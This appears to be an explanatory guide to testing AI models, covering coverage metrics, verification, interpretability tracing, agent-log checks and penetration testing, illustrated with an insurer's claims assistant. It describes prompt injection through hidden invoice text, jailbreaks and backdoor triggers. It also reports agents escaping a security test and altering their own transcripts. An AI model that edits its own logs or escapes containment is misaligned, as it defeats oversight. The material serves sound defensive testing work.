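Comparing two versions on 500 claims reveals changes only in the kinds of claim that the tester included. If none of the 500 exercises some part of the model's learned behaviour, the comparisons will miss any fault there. Programmers look for such gaps by measuring coverage, and since 2017 researchers have tried to do the same for neural networks.

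### Statements, branches and paths

Suppose the payout function must also deduct 10% from late claims. Under the policy, the deduction comes before the £5,000 limit, but the programmer has applied the limit first. The tester tries an on-time claim for £9,000 and a late claim for £1,200, each with a £200 excess. The function correctly pays £5,000 and £900.

Statement coverage is the share of lines that have run, and these two tests run them all. Branch coverage is the share of the program's possible decision outcomes that have occurred. It is also 100%, because the tests include claims above and below the limit, and both late and on-time claims. Path coverage is the share of complete routes through the code that have been run. Two yes-or-no decisions make four routes, and the tests have run only two of them. A late claim for £9,000 follows a third route, where the function pays £4,500 instead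 of £5,000.

Ten such decisions make 1,024 routes, so full path coverage is rarely practical. For the most critical aircraft software, aviation guidance uses a compromise called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition can change the decision on its own. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) works through a rule with three conditions, for which four tests are enough to achieve MC/DC. An insurance equivalent might be "pay if the cause is fire or a burst pipe, and the policy is in force".

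| Test | Fire | Burst pipe | Policy in force | Pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Every condition and the decision take both values across tests 1 and 2, but these two tests don't show which condition changed the decision. Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the fire, tests 3 and 4 only in the pipe, and tests 1 and 4 only in whether the policy is in force. The decision changes within each of these pairs.

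*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons why coverage is useful for ordinary code. Inputs that run the same part of a program tend to succeed or fail together, so one test can represent many. Aiming for high coverage also makes testers run rarely used code, which may contain faults. Coverage measures for neural networks are useful only if something similar is true of networks.

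### Counting active neurons

A neuron is a small unit of calculation in a network. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. The most popular such function in older networks, ReLU, leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Neuron coverage, introduced in 2017 with a testing tool called DeepXplore, treats neurons like lines of code:

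neuron coverage = number of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test ÷ number of neurons

Take a network with one input x, which can be anything from 0 to 6, and two neurons:

h1 = max(0, x − 1)

h2 = max(0, 3 − x)

The specification says the network's output, h1 + h2, must not exceed 4. A tester tries x = 2. Both neurons output 1, so neuron coverage is 100% with a threshold of 0. The network outputs 2, so the test passes. But every input above 5 breaks the limit. For example, the output is 5 at x = 6.

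Later criteria demand more than one activation per neuron.

- *K-multisection coverage* divides the range of values that each neuron took on the training data into k equal sections, and counts how many sections the tests reach.
- *Boundary coverage* counts how often the tests push neurons outside that range.
- *Top-k coverage* counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer on at least one test.

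In the example, h1 ranges from 0 to 5 and h2 from 0 to 3. With two sections per neuron, x = 2 reaches only the lower half of each range, so coverage is 50%. Adding x = 0 and x = 4 raises it to 100%, and the network passes those tests too. With five sections per neuron, the top section of h1 starts at 4. Reaching it requires an input of at least 5, so the tester would almost certainly find the fault. Whether full coverage exposes the fault therefore depends on k, the number of sections per neuron, and the tester has no way to know in advance how large k must be.

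Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC by treating a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Their *sign-sign coverage* applies to pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. Two tests cover a pair if the earlier neuron switches on or off between them, no other neuron in its layer does, and the later neuron switches as well. Three variants replace one or both switches with a large change in value.

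Sign-sign coverage is much harder to achieve than neuron coverage, because changing an input usually switches many neurons at once. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports both measures for the standard test sets of five image networks. With a threshold of 0, neuron coverage ranged from 68% to 100%, while sign-sign coverage ranged from 6% to 44%. Neuron coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. In one network it was 99% at a threshold of 0.5 and 14% at 0.75.

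Even a demanding criterion records only which neurons were active. Finding out whether they influenced a particular answer takes causal tracing of that output.

### Activation patterns as paths

The closest counterpart of a path is an activation pattern, the list of which neurons are on and off for a given input. The two-neuron network has four conceivable patterns, one of which no input can produce.

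| h1 | h2 | Inputs | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | on | 0 to 1 | 3 − x | 3, at x = 0 |
| on | on | between 1 and 3 | 2 | 2 |
| on | off | 3 to 6 | x − 1 | 5, at x = 6 |
| off | off | none | | |

The test x = 2 exercises one of the three reachable patterns. The tests x = 0, 2 and 4 exercise all three, and the network passes each one. Full path coverage still misses the violation, because some inputs on a path can pass while others fail. With h1 on and h2 off, the network meets its specification up to x = 5 and violates it for larger x.

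A verifier is a program that checks, all at once, every input that produces the same pattern of active neurons. It can do this because a ReLU network is linear once you fix which neurons are on, meaning that its output is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

1. *Write the pattern as inequalities.* "h1 on, h2 off" means x ≥ 1 and x ≥ 3, and the permitted range adds 0 ≤ x ≤ 6.
2. *Write the output as a linear formula.* Here it is x − 1.
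3. *Find its largest value under those inequalities.* This is a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves efficiently. The answer is 5, at x = 6.
4. *Compare it with the specification.* Since 5 is more than 4, the verifier reports x = 6 as a counterexample.

The verifier can discard the pattern with both neurons off, because it requires both x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 3, which is impossible. If the limit had been 5 instead of 4, every pattern would have passed, and the verifier would have proved that no input between 0 and 6 breaks the rule, which no number of individual tests could do.

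### What verifiers can handle

A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ patterns. With 300 neurons, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one. Many of them may be unreachable, as in the example, but working out which ones also takes a lot of computation. Sun and colleagues describe covering every pattern as computationally intractable.

Practical verifiers therefore try to rule out many patterns together by calculating bounds. In the example, h1 is at most 5 and h2 at most 3, so the output is at most 8. This bound is valid but too loose to prove a limit of 5, because the two neurons never reach their maximums on the same input. The verifier can tighten it by splitting the range at x = 3. Below 3, h1 is at most 2 and h2 at most 3. Above 3, h1 is at most 5 and h2 is 0. The output is at most 5 in both halves, so the verifier can prove the limit with one split, without listing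 the patterns. In a large network the bounds become looser with each layer, and the number of splits needed can still grow exponentially.

How much these tools can prove depends on the property as well as the size of the network. Benchmarks in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, have ranged from aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. For the small networks, a property can cover a wide range of distances and speeds. For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness, meaning that the label of one particular image stays the same when its pixels change by no more than a small amount. A proof about a very large network may therefore cover only a single image and slightly altered versions of it.

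A proof also covers only the property that somebody wrote down. "Pay only genuine, covered claims" is not a formula about a network's input and output numbers, so the insurer has nothing to give the verifier. The insurer's language model is also unsuitable. Most current language models use smooth functions instead of ReLU, and their attention layers multiply activations together, so fixing which neurons are on does not make the network linear. Verification would be realistic if the insurer had, say, a small ReLU network that scored claims for fraud from a dozen numbers, and wanted to prove that raising the number of previous frauds never lowers the score. Even then, many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its results.

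### Coverage rises with any new input

Early studies supported neuron coverage by showing that it rose when adversarial inputs (inputs altered slightly to make the model fail) were added to a test set. But adding them also made the test set larger. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) separated the two effects. An initial set of 5,000 ordinary images gave a k-multisection coverage of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.8%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%.

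They then built hundreds of equal-sized test sets with different shares of adversarial images, for nine combinations of model and dataset. Neuron-based coverage generally did not show even a moderate positive correlation with the share of inputs that caused errors. *Surprise coverage*, which is based on how far the network's activations are from those on its training data, did better. One version was at least moderately correlated with errors in more than half of the nine cases.

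In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether coverage detects faults in language models, including BERT, T5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama. They took 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly and made two copies of each with small changes to letters or words, one that left the model's answer unchanged and one that made it wrong. If coverage detects faults, the copies that caused errors should increase it clearly more than the copies that didn't.

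The erroneous copies raised coverage hardly any more than the harmless ones did. For models built like Llama, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with the harmless copies and 22.1 points with the erroneous ones. Averaged over all criteria and types of model, the difference was only 0.32 points (0.28 elsewhere in the paper). Many of the differences were statistically significant, so coverage does respond to errors, but far too weakly to help a tester. On some criteria, coverage could not rise at all. In BERT, the original texts had already activated every neuron at the lowest threshold.

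One reason may be that Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's output over the whole text. A language model calculates this output once for every token. Averaging makes the calculation manageable, but it can hide an unusual activation on the one word that caused the error.

Test inputs can also expose a serious fault without raising neuron coverage. Usman and colleagues trained a digit classifier on data containing a backdoor, so that a white square in the corner of an image made the model answer "7". Its accuracy was 98.6% on normal images and 10.4% on images with the square. When they replaced up to a tenth of a normal test set with images containing the square, neuron coverage and all four versions of MC/DC stayed almost the same or fell slightly, but k-multisection and boundary coverage rose.

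### Coverage as a measure of variety

Coverage does better at measuring how varied a test set is. Ren and colleagues compared sets of real texts with sets made by slightly altering a few texts many times, and the coverage criteria ranked the sets as expected in 44 of 56 cases. In 30 of 33 cases, the criteria also correctly ranked sets by how many categories of text the sets contained. But neuron coverage, the simplest criterion, fails even at this task. In Usman and colleagues' experiments, 800 images of a single digit gave 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0, as did 800 images of all ten digits. On another network, a tenth of the test set was enough to reach maximum coverage.

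Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, dispute the assumption behind the expected rankings that a set of slightly altered copies produces less varied activations in the network. They found that copies of 100 randomly chosen images produced most of the variety in activations that a full set of 10,000 did.

Kim and colleagues mainly criticize neural coverage (NLC), a leading criterion from 2023 that adds up how much the neurons' outputs vary, and vary together, across a test set. NLC avoids thresholds and sections, but adding tests can lower its score, as they show with one neuron. If two tests give outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's designers suggested ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. Starting with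 5 and −5 gives a final score of 62.5, while starting with 10 and −10 gives 100. In real image networks, shuffling the same tests changed the score by up to 10.4%.

Kim and colleagues conclude that a coverage criterion needs three properties: adding a test must never lower the score, the order of the tests must not matter, and the score must have a known maximum so the tester knows when to stop. NLC has no maximum, and more than 89% of its value came from the last layer of each network they tested. Plain neuron coverage has all three properties but still misses the fault in the two-neuron network, so these properties alone are not enough.

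### Using coverage to search for failures

A weak signal can still help an automated search that uses it thousands of times. In coverage-guided fuzzing, a program alters existing test inputs at random, keeps the altered versions that increase coverage, and alters those further. Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 texts this way. Without guidance, 15.89% of them made the model fail. With three coverage criteria combined, 20.45% did, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. (The paper's introduction puts the gain at 3.35%, but the counts of 1,589 and 2,045 failures support the larger figure.)

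Plain neuron coverage produced 15 more failures than random changes, a difference that could easily be chance. The combined criteria took about 265 seconds for classification tasks and more than two hours for tasks such as translation. The study does not report how many failures random changes would have found with that extra time, which a tester would want to know when choosing between the two methods.

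### Measuring only what matters for safety

Most of a language model's activity has nothing to do with the property under test. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, therefore measure coverage only along directions in the model's internal activations that are related to safety. They start with about 100 harmful prompts, record the model's activations in its middle layers, and use a standard statistical method (principal component analysis) to find the 64 directions in which those activations vary most. A test prompt's score on direction j is

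fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the model's activation for the prompt, μ is the average activation for the original harmful prompts, and vⱼ is the direction. The simplest of RACC's six criteria is the share of directions on which at least one test scores above a threshold. Others count pairs of directions that are active together, or the clusters of harmful prompts that the tests reach.

Wei and colleagues added prompts of various kinds to a set of harmful prompts. The table gives the increase in coverage, averaged across three models with about 7 billion parameters, on two collections of harmful prompts.

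| Prompts added | Neuron-based criteria | RACC |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 21.6% and 43.3% | 0.8% and 2.7% |
| Rephrased copies of existing prompts | 7.8% and 21.7% | 1.7% and 6.7% |
| Further harmful prompts | 8.8% and 7.9% | 5.8% and 11.0% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 9.6% and 12.9% | 7.7% and 17.9% |

The neuron-based criteria rank harmless requests as the best addition to a safety test, while RACC ranks successful jailbreaks first on both collections. This comparison depends on the researchers' own view of what a good criterion should reward, much like the rankings that Kim and colleagues criticise. In a more practical second experiment, Wei and colleagues mixed useful prompts with an equal number of harmless or repetitive ones, and used coverage to decide which batches to run first. After half the batches from one collection, 70% of the prompts chosen by RACC were useful, compared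 with 25% for the neuron-based criteria, which was worse than choosing at random.

RACC's criteria are shares of a fixed list, so they also have the three properties that Kim and colleagues require. When the test prompts came from categories of harm that were missing from the original 100 prompts, coverage was 25% lower than when they came from the same categories. The researchers intended this, since it shows that the score reflects specific kinds of harm. But a tester who forgets a kind of attack when choosing the original prompts can get a high score without ever testing for it. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works on leading models.

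### When coverage is worth computing

An insurer that rents its model through an API can't compute any of these measures, because they require access to the model's activations. It can still measure ordinary code coverage for the software around the model and check which conditions, such as types of damage and currencies, its test inputs cover.

If the insurer runs an open-weight model, a target such as "90% neuron coverage before release" would be a mistake, since a few ordinary claims might be enough to reach it. Coverage is more useful for finding gaps in a test set. The tester can compare 500 recent live claims with 500 test claims and see which sections of the neurons' ranges only the live claims reach. The two sets must be the same size because a larger set nearly always covers more. Reading the live claims that reach those sections may reveal a kind of claim that the test set lacks.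 For security tests, a criterion like RACC can help the tester choose which of many thousands of candidate attacks to run first.

Testers can also use activations to reduce the number of inputs they need to label. In their 2019 experiments, Li and colleagues divided the range of each neuron in the last hidden layer into sections, as k-multisection coverage does. They then chose a small sample whose spread across the sections matched that of all the data collected in use, rather than trying to reach every section. Common kinds of input therefore counted for more than rare ones. They needed about half as many labelled inputs as with random sampling to estimate accuracy with the same precision. Grouping inputs by the model's own confidence was simpler, but it worked badly when the model did not suit the new data, because the model's confidence was then unreliable.

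The insurer needed about 3,460 decided claims to measure 90% accuracy to within one percentage point. Halving that number would save a claims handler about seven weeks. The experiments used image networks, so the insurer should first try the method on claims its staff have already decided, where it can compare the estimates with the true accuracy.

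## Tracing the steps that led to an output

Suppose the claims assistant refers a simple burst-pipe claim to a person instead of paying it. To fix the fault, the insurer needs to know what caused the referral, which neuron coverage cannot show. The insurer can look for the cause in two kinds of trace. Internal traces consist of values calculated inside the model and help to explain failures that the tester has already found. An agent's log lists its actions, such as opening a policy or making a payment, and is easier to turn into tests that run after every change.

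### Activation patching

An activation is any value that the model calculates while producing its output, such as the output of one neuron. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another and measures how much the output changes. Suppose the claimant wrote, "My brother-in-law, a plumber, turned off the water," and the assistant would have paid the claim if the brother-in-law had been a teacher. The scores below are invented.

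1. *Choose two inputs* that differ in one respect and get different answers. Swapping one word for another with the same number of tokens keeps the rest of the text aligned.
2. *Run both and store the activations.* Also record the score for "pay" minus the score for "refer". Say this is −1 for the plumber and 2 for the teacher.
3. *Run the plumber claim again, overwriting one activation* with the teacher claim's value from the same place. The model calculates everything after that point as usual.
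4. *Measure how much of the gap this closes.* If the score difference rises from −1 to 1.4, the copy has closed 2.4 ÷ 3 = 80% of the gap.
5. *Repeat for other places in the model* to find where copying has a large effect.

The two-neuron network from the discussion of coverage is small enough to patch by hand. Its neurons are h1 = max(0, x − 1) and h2 = max(0, 3 − x), and their sum must not exceed 4. An input of 2 gives 1 + 1 = 2, while an input of 6 gives 5 + 0 = 5 and breaks the limit. Copying h1's value of 5 into the run on 2 raises the output from 2 to 6. Copying h2's value of 0 instead lowers the output from 2 to 1, so the violation comes from h1.

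In this example, the first patched run combines h1 = 5 with h2 = 1, which no real input can produce. In a language model, an artificial combination like this may cause behaviour that would never occur in use, so the tester should use real inputs to confirm a large effect.

A small effect from patching is also hard to interpret, because other parts of the model may do the same job. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A tester who patched those neurons one at a time might wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

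### Attribution graphs

Patching shows where a cause is, but not what the copied value represents. An attribution graph is meant to show both, for one output token on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds these graphs.

The researchers first train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the combined output of the model's neurons. The transcoder does this with *features*, which are learned units, only a few of which are active at once. People label a feature by reading the texts that activate it. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of about 235 active per token.

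The transcoder is an imperfect copy. When the researchers put one in place of the neurons of a smaller, 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only 50% of test prompts. (They had left out the prompts that the model found easy.) For each prompt they study, they therefore add correction terms to make up the difference. They also hold the model's attention fixed, attention being the mechanism that moves information from one token's position to another. The output then matches exactly, and the influence of one feature on a later one becomes a simple product:

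influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The influences on a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of these connections, so a program removes the least important parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and connection points, and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%.

One of the published graphs shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model runs several calculations in parallel instead of adding the units and carrying the one, as children learn to do. In one calculation, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates features for sums ending in 5. In another, features for "about 30" and "about 59" activate a feature for sums near 92. The model outputs 95, which is near 92 and ends in 5.

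The graph is only a hypothesis, because the transcoder may reach the same output by a different mechanism from the original model's. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model. When they reversed the sign of the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. Reversing "ends in 9" should then give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The predicted separation between the last-digit and approximate-size calculations held up better than the predicted answers. Interfering with the approximate sizes did not affect the last-digit calculation.

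Across many graphs, the researchers also compared the influence assigned to a pair of features with the effect of switching off the earlier one, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.72. They then made the same change in the original model and in the transcoder version. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A tester should therefore trust a single link in a graph more than a long chain of links.

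According to Knowledge Atlas, an online collection of research notes, the graphs give satisfying insight for only about 25% of prompts, which is good enough for exploration but not for analysing prompts in batches. One reason many graphs explain little is that they don't show why attention moved information from one place to another. In another of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph traces the three letters back to their words, but "National" has almost no influence in it. The researchers suspect that the word acts mainly through attention.

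### Reading the neurons themselves

Researchers built transcoders because individual neurons seemed unreadable. For example, one neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If neurons are more readable than that, a tester could trace the model itself instead of a copy that might work differently. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to trace circuits directly through neurons.

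In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its early evidence. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that in one open language model about 90% of these have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

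Shone and Dunlap studied what a neuron adds to the model's output on a particular occasion. One neuron in Llama 3.1 promotes the token "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its contribution is the same each time, even though the texts that activate it seem unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

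*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of one open model by Cammarata and his colleagues at Goodfire. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the model's expert neurons (which it uses only for some tokens) raised its prediction error by just 2.9%. Written descriptions of the neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, which is an easier test than telling apart two similar passages.

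Being able to read each neuron isn't enough to make a large model readable, because even a small share of its neurons is a lot to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one minute per neuron, a person would need more than two working years to read the neurons the largest model needs for a single token. Automated tools could do much of that reading, and a particular behaviour may depend on far fewer neurons.

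### What a tester can use now

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced this change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This work includes finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring activations directly.

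That suits a tester diagnosing a known failure. If the insurer runs an open-weight model, it can use the software that Anthropic released with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). According to PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, the package calculates a graph, displays it, and lets the user set features to chosen values and see how the output responds. It needs a transcoder already trained for that model.

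Suppose the graph for the plumber claim contains features for earlier repair work, and suppressing them changes the answer to "pay". The assistant may be treating any mention of a tradesman as a sign that the damage is old. The tester should test this with new claims that mention electricians and roofers. If the assistant refers those too, the explanation has predicted new failures, and the tester can add the claims to the regression tests. If it pays them, the explanation was wrong or too broad.

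Internal traces can also reveal problems that don't show in outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. However, classifiers trained on labelled examples usually detected harmful text better than neurons did.

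*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer approach that translates activations into ordinary language. One model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated the situation as a test without mentioning this in its text. Because the training rewards accurate rebuilding, not true descriptions, the researchers confirmed their findings by independent methods.

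None of these tools can prove that a model has no other route to a bad answer. A graph covers one token on one prompt, after a program has removed the parts that mattered least to that token. An insurer that wanted proof that its assistant never uses a claimant's name would need an explanation of the weights that holds for every input. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes one obstacle, observed in a single-layer model. Large weights can connect features that are never active together, which suggests a function that the model doesn't have.

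Agents' outputs are even harder to trace. Google DeepMind's team wrote that most existing techniques struggle with agentic behaviour and long chains of thought (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). A model's written reasoning cannot make up for this, because it may omit what drove the answer. But an agent also leaves a record of its actions.

### Turning an agent's log into a test

Suppose the insurer has given the assistant tools for reading policies and making payments. The log below records how the assistant handles a claim for a burst pipe.

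| Step | Action | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the claim | Burst pipe, £1,200, policy H-81 |
| 2 | Look up the customer's past claims | None |
| 3 | Calculate the payout with a £200 excess | £1,000 |
| 4 | Pay £1,000 | Payment made |

The policy covers burst pipes and has a £200 excess, so the decision is right. But the agent never opened the policy. It assumed the damage was covered, and the log contains no source for the excess. The agent probably used £200 because it is a common figure. If 95% of customers who claim for burst pipes are covered, an agent that always assumes cover will be right about cover 95% of the time, and a test of the result alone will miss the fault until it includes a customer who isn't covered.

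A program can check the log for several kinds of fault.

- *Missing steps.* The agent must open the policy named in the claim, and the tool must return it successfully. A call that ended in an error doesn't count.
- *Forbidden steps.* The agent must not open another customer's file or pay the same claim twice.
- *Wrong order.* For every payment at step i, the agent must have received the policy at some earlier step j < i. Opening it after paying is too late.
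- *Unsupported values.* Every figure that the agent uses in a payment must come from an earlier reply or from a calculation on earlier replies. The £200 fails this check.

Suppose the agent decides 450 of 500 test claims correctly, but pays or rejects 19 of those 450 without opening the policy. Its accuracy by the usual measure is 90%. If only correct decisions that followed the rules count, accuracy is 431 ÷ 500, or 86.2%. The insurer should report both figures, because the first describes the results on these claims and the second better indicates how the agent will perform when policies vary more.

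The harness or the tools should write the log, not the agent. Henry reports that agents escaped a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in July 2026 and had researched how to edit their own transcripts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later found alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The alterations it found were small, but it could not rule out more skilful ones that it had missed.

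### Several valid paths

People usually object to testing an agent's steps because there are many good ways to do a task. One agent looks up past claims first, another reads the policy first, and a third never needs the past claims. A test that requires one exact sequence would fail two of them for no good reason. It would also penalise a new model that found a shorter route.

A test should require only the essential steps and let the others vary. A step is essential if the insurer would reject a run without it even when the result was right. Reading the policy is essential because the policy determines what the insurer owes. It also helps to specify the information the agent must have instead of the tool it must use. If a later version of the harness puts the policy text in the prompt, the agent will no longer need to call the policy tool, and a rule requiring that call would fail every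 run.

This mostly answers the objection, but someone still has to decide which steps are essential. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, May 2026) proposes inferring them from 2 to 10 logs of successful runs. The method merges the logs into one graph, with branches where the runs differed, and then looks for dominators, a term from compiler theory. Step d dominates step s if every path from the start to s passes through d. The method treats the steps that dominate the end of the task as essential.

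For the claims agent, three good logs might be:

- read claim, open policy, pay
- read claim, open policy, view photographs, pay
- read claim, look up past claims, open policy, pay

Every path to "pay" includes "read claim" and "open policy", while the photographs and past claims are optional. A new run passes if it contains the essential steps in the right order, with any other steps in between, and ends in the right place. The log in the table contains two of the three essential steps, counting "pay" as one, so its coverage is 67% and it fails.

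Sharma and colleagues tested the method on an agent that operates a code editor through its screen. They learned the essential steps from three successful runs and judged 25 others, 14 of which had failed. The method classified all 25 correctly. The agent's own reports of success or failure were 82.2% accurate, though that percentage doesn't match any whole number of runs out of 25. The researchers describe the test as preliminary and synthetic. All 11 product bugs came from one planted fault, a missing extension. A perfect score on 25 runs could still mean a true accuracy as low as 86%.

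The method was much worse at explaining failures. When classifying each failure as an agent error or a product bug, it correctly identified 1 of 3 agent errors and 8 of 11 product bugs. That is 9 correct out of 14, while labelling every failure a product bug would have got 11 right.

A tester who borrows the method should also watch for four problems that follow from its design.

- *Too few examples.* If good runs include an optional step 70% of the time, all three examples will contain it 34% of the time, and the method will treat it as essential. With ten examples, this falls to 3%.
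- *Lucky examples.* If one of the "good" runs paid correctly without opening the policy, opening it becomes optional. Someone has to check the steps of the example runs, not just their results.
- *Steps that can come in either order.* Suppose one run opens the policy and then the photographs, and another does the reverse. If the method merges them action by action, the graph contains a path that goes from the policy straight to payment and another that goes from the photographs straight to payment. Neither step is on every path, so both become optional.
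- *Forbidden steps.* The method tolerates any extra step, including opening another customer's file.

The insurer could use the method to suggest rules from its logs, then have someone who knows the claims process correct the list and add the prohibitions.

### Recording and replaying tool replies

To run these tests after every change, the insurer needs the agent's environment to stay the same. Record and replay keeps it constant by storing each tool call and its reply during one run. In later runs, the harness intercepts the agent's calls and returns the stored replies, so the model runs live without accessing a real policy or bank account.

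Replaying a recorded run fails when the agent makes a call that isn't in the recording. For example, it might search the policy for "escape of water" when the recorded run searched for "burst pipe". Sharma and colleagues note that similar tools for testing screens fail on small differences in appearance or timing. The tester can reduce the problem by matching calls only on the arguments that matter, such as the policy number, and returning the whole document whatever the search terms. An unmatched call should stop the test and be labelled separately from other failures, because the recording has a gap and the agent may not be at fault.

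Stored replies also become wrong when an action changes the data they report. After the agent makes a payment, a check of past payments should include it, but the recorded reply may still list none, and the agent may pay again. For such tools, a small simulated database that the tester resets before each run is better than a recording.

Replay can also test whether the policy affected the agent's decision, since a log can show only that the agent opened it. The tester can replay claims that the agent rightly paid, replacing only the policy in one reply with a policy that expired a month before the damage. If the agent still pays, it did not take the expiry date into account. This method is like activation patching, but it works even with a model rented through an API because the tester swaps a document instead of an activation.

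## Testing how easily an attacker can break the system

An agent's decisions depend on the documents it reads, so a dishonest claimant can influence those decisions by writing some of the documents. A penetration test measures how easily such an attack succeeds.

In ordinary software, a tester who opens another customer's file has found a missing check, and adding the check stops the attack. When the claims assistant follows instructions written in white text on a repair invoice, there may be no faulty line of code to fix. The model learned in training to follow instructions, and it receives the insurer's instructions and the invoice as one stream of text. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025 by the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI), attributes agent hijacking to this lack of separation between trusted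 instructions and untrusted data. Training the model to ignore one wording may leave it vulnerable to another.

The insurer still needs an ordinary penetration test, because a thief who can log in to the payment system doesn't need to trick a model. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, warns that conventional weaknesses in software and networks often matter more than attacks specific to AI.

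### How attackers reach a model

Attacks on learned systems fall into three broad classes.

- *Altered inputs.* The attacker words or edits an input so that the model misjudges it. Jailbreaks belong here.
- *Instructions hidden in documents.* The attacker plants text in an email, web page or invoice that the model will read while working for somebody else. This is prompt injection. CAISI calls it agent hijacking when it makes an agent take a harmful action.
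- *Poisoned training data.* The attacker adds examples to the data before training, so that the finished model misbehaves when it meets a particular trigger.

Researchers began studying altered inputs on image classifiers in about 2013. Changes too small for a person to notice could change the label, and in one well-known experiment a classifier labelled an altered stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Researchers proposed dozens of defences, which others regularly broke with variants of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple algorithms broke these defences far better than people could. Attacks on language models have been harder to automate, because text can't be changed in tiny steps as a pixel can, and a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect.

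### Setting up the test

Penetrability depends on the attacker, so the tester begins by describing one. This description is called a threat model.

1. *Name the forbidden result.* "The assistant pays a claim on an expired policy" is a good choice, because a program can check it in the payment log. "The assistant behaves unsafely" is too vague to count.
2. *State the attacker's access.* Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels. The attacker may have the model's weights and see its internal values, may see only the probabilities of its outputs, or may see only the outputs.
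3. *State what the attacker knows.* Security testers usually assume that the attacker knows how the defences work, since a defence that depends on secrecy fails as soon as someone talks.
4. *Set a budget* of attempts, working hours, computing time or money.
5. *Test the model alone, then the whole system.*
6. *Let the attackers adapt.* They should see what happened to each attempt and change the next one. They should also develop attacks on some claims and measure success on others, because an attack tuned to one claim may work nowhere else.
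7. *Repair the weaknesses and test again.*

The tests should run on an isolated copy with simulated payments, since models have entered real systems during security tests.

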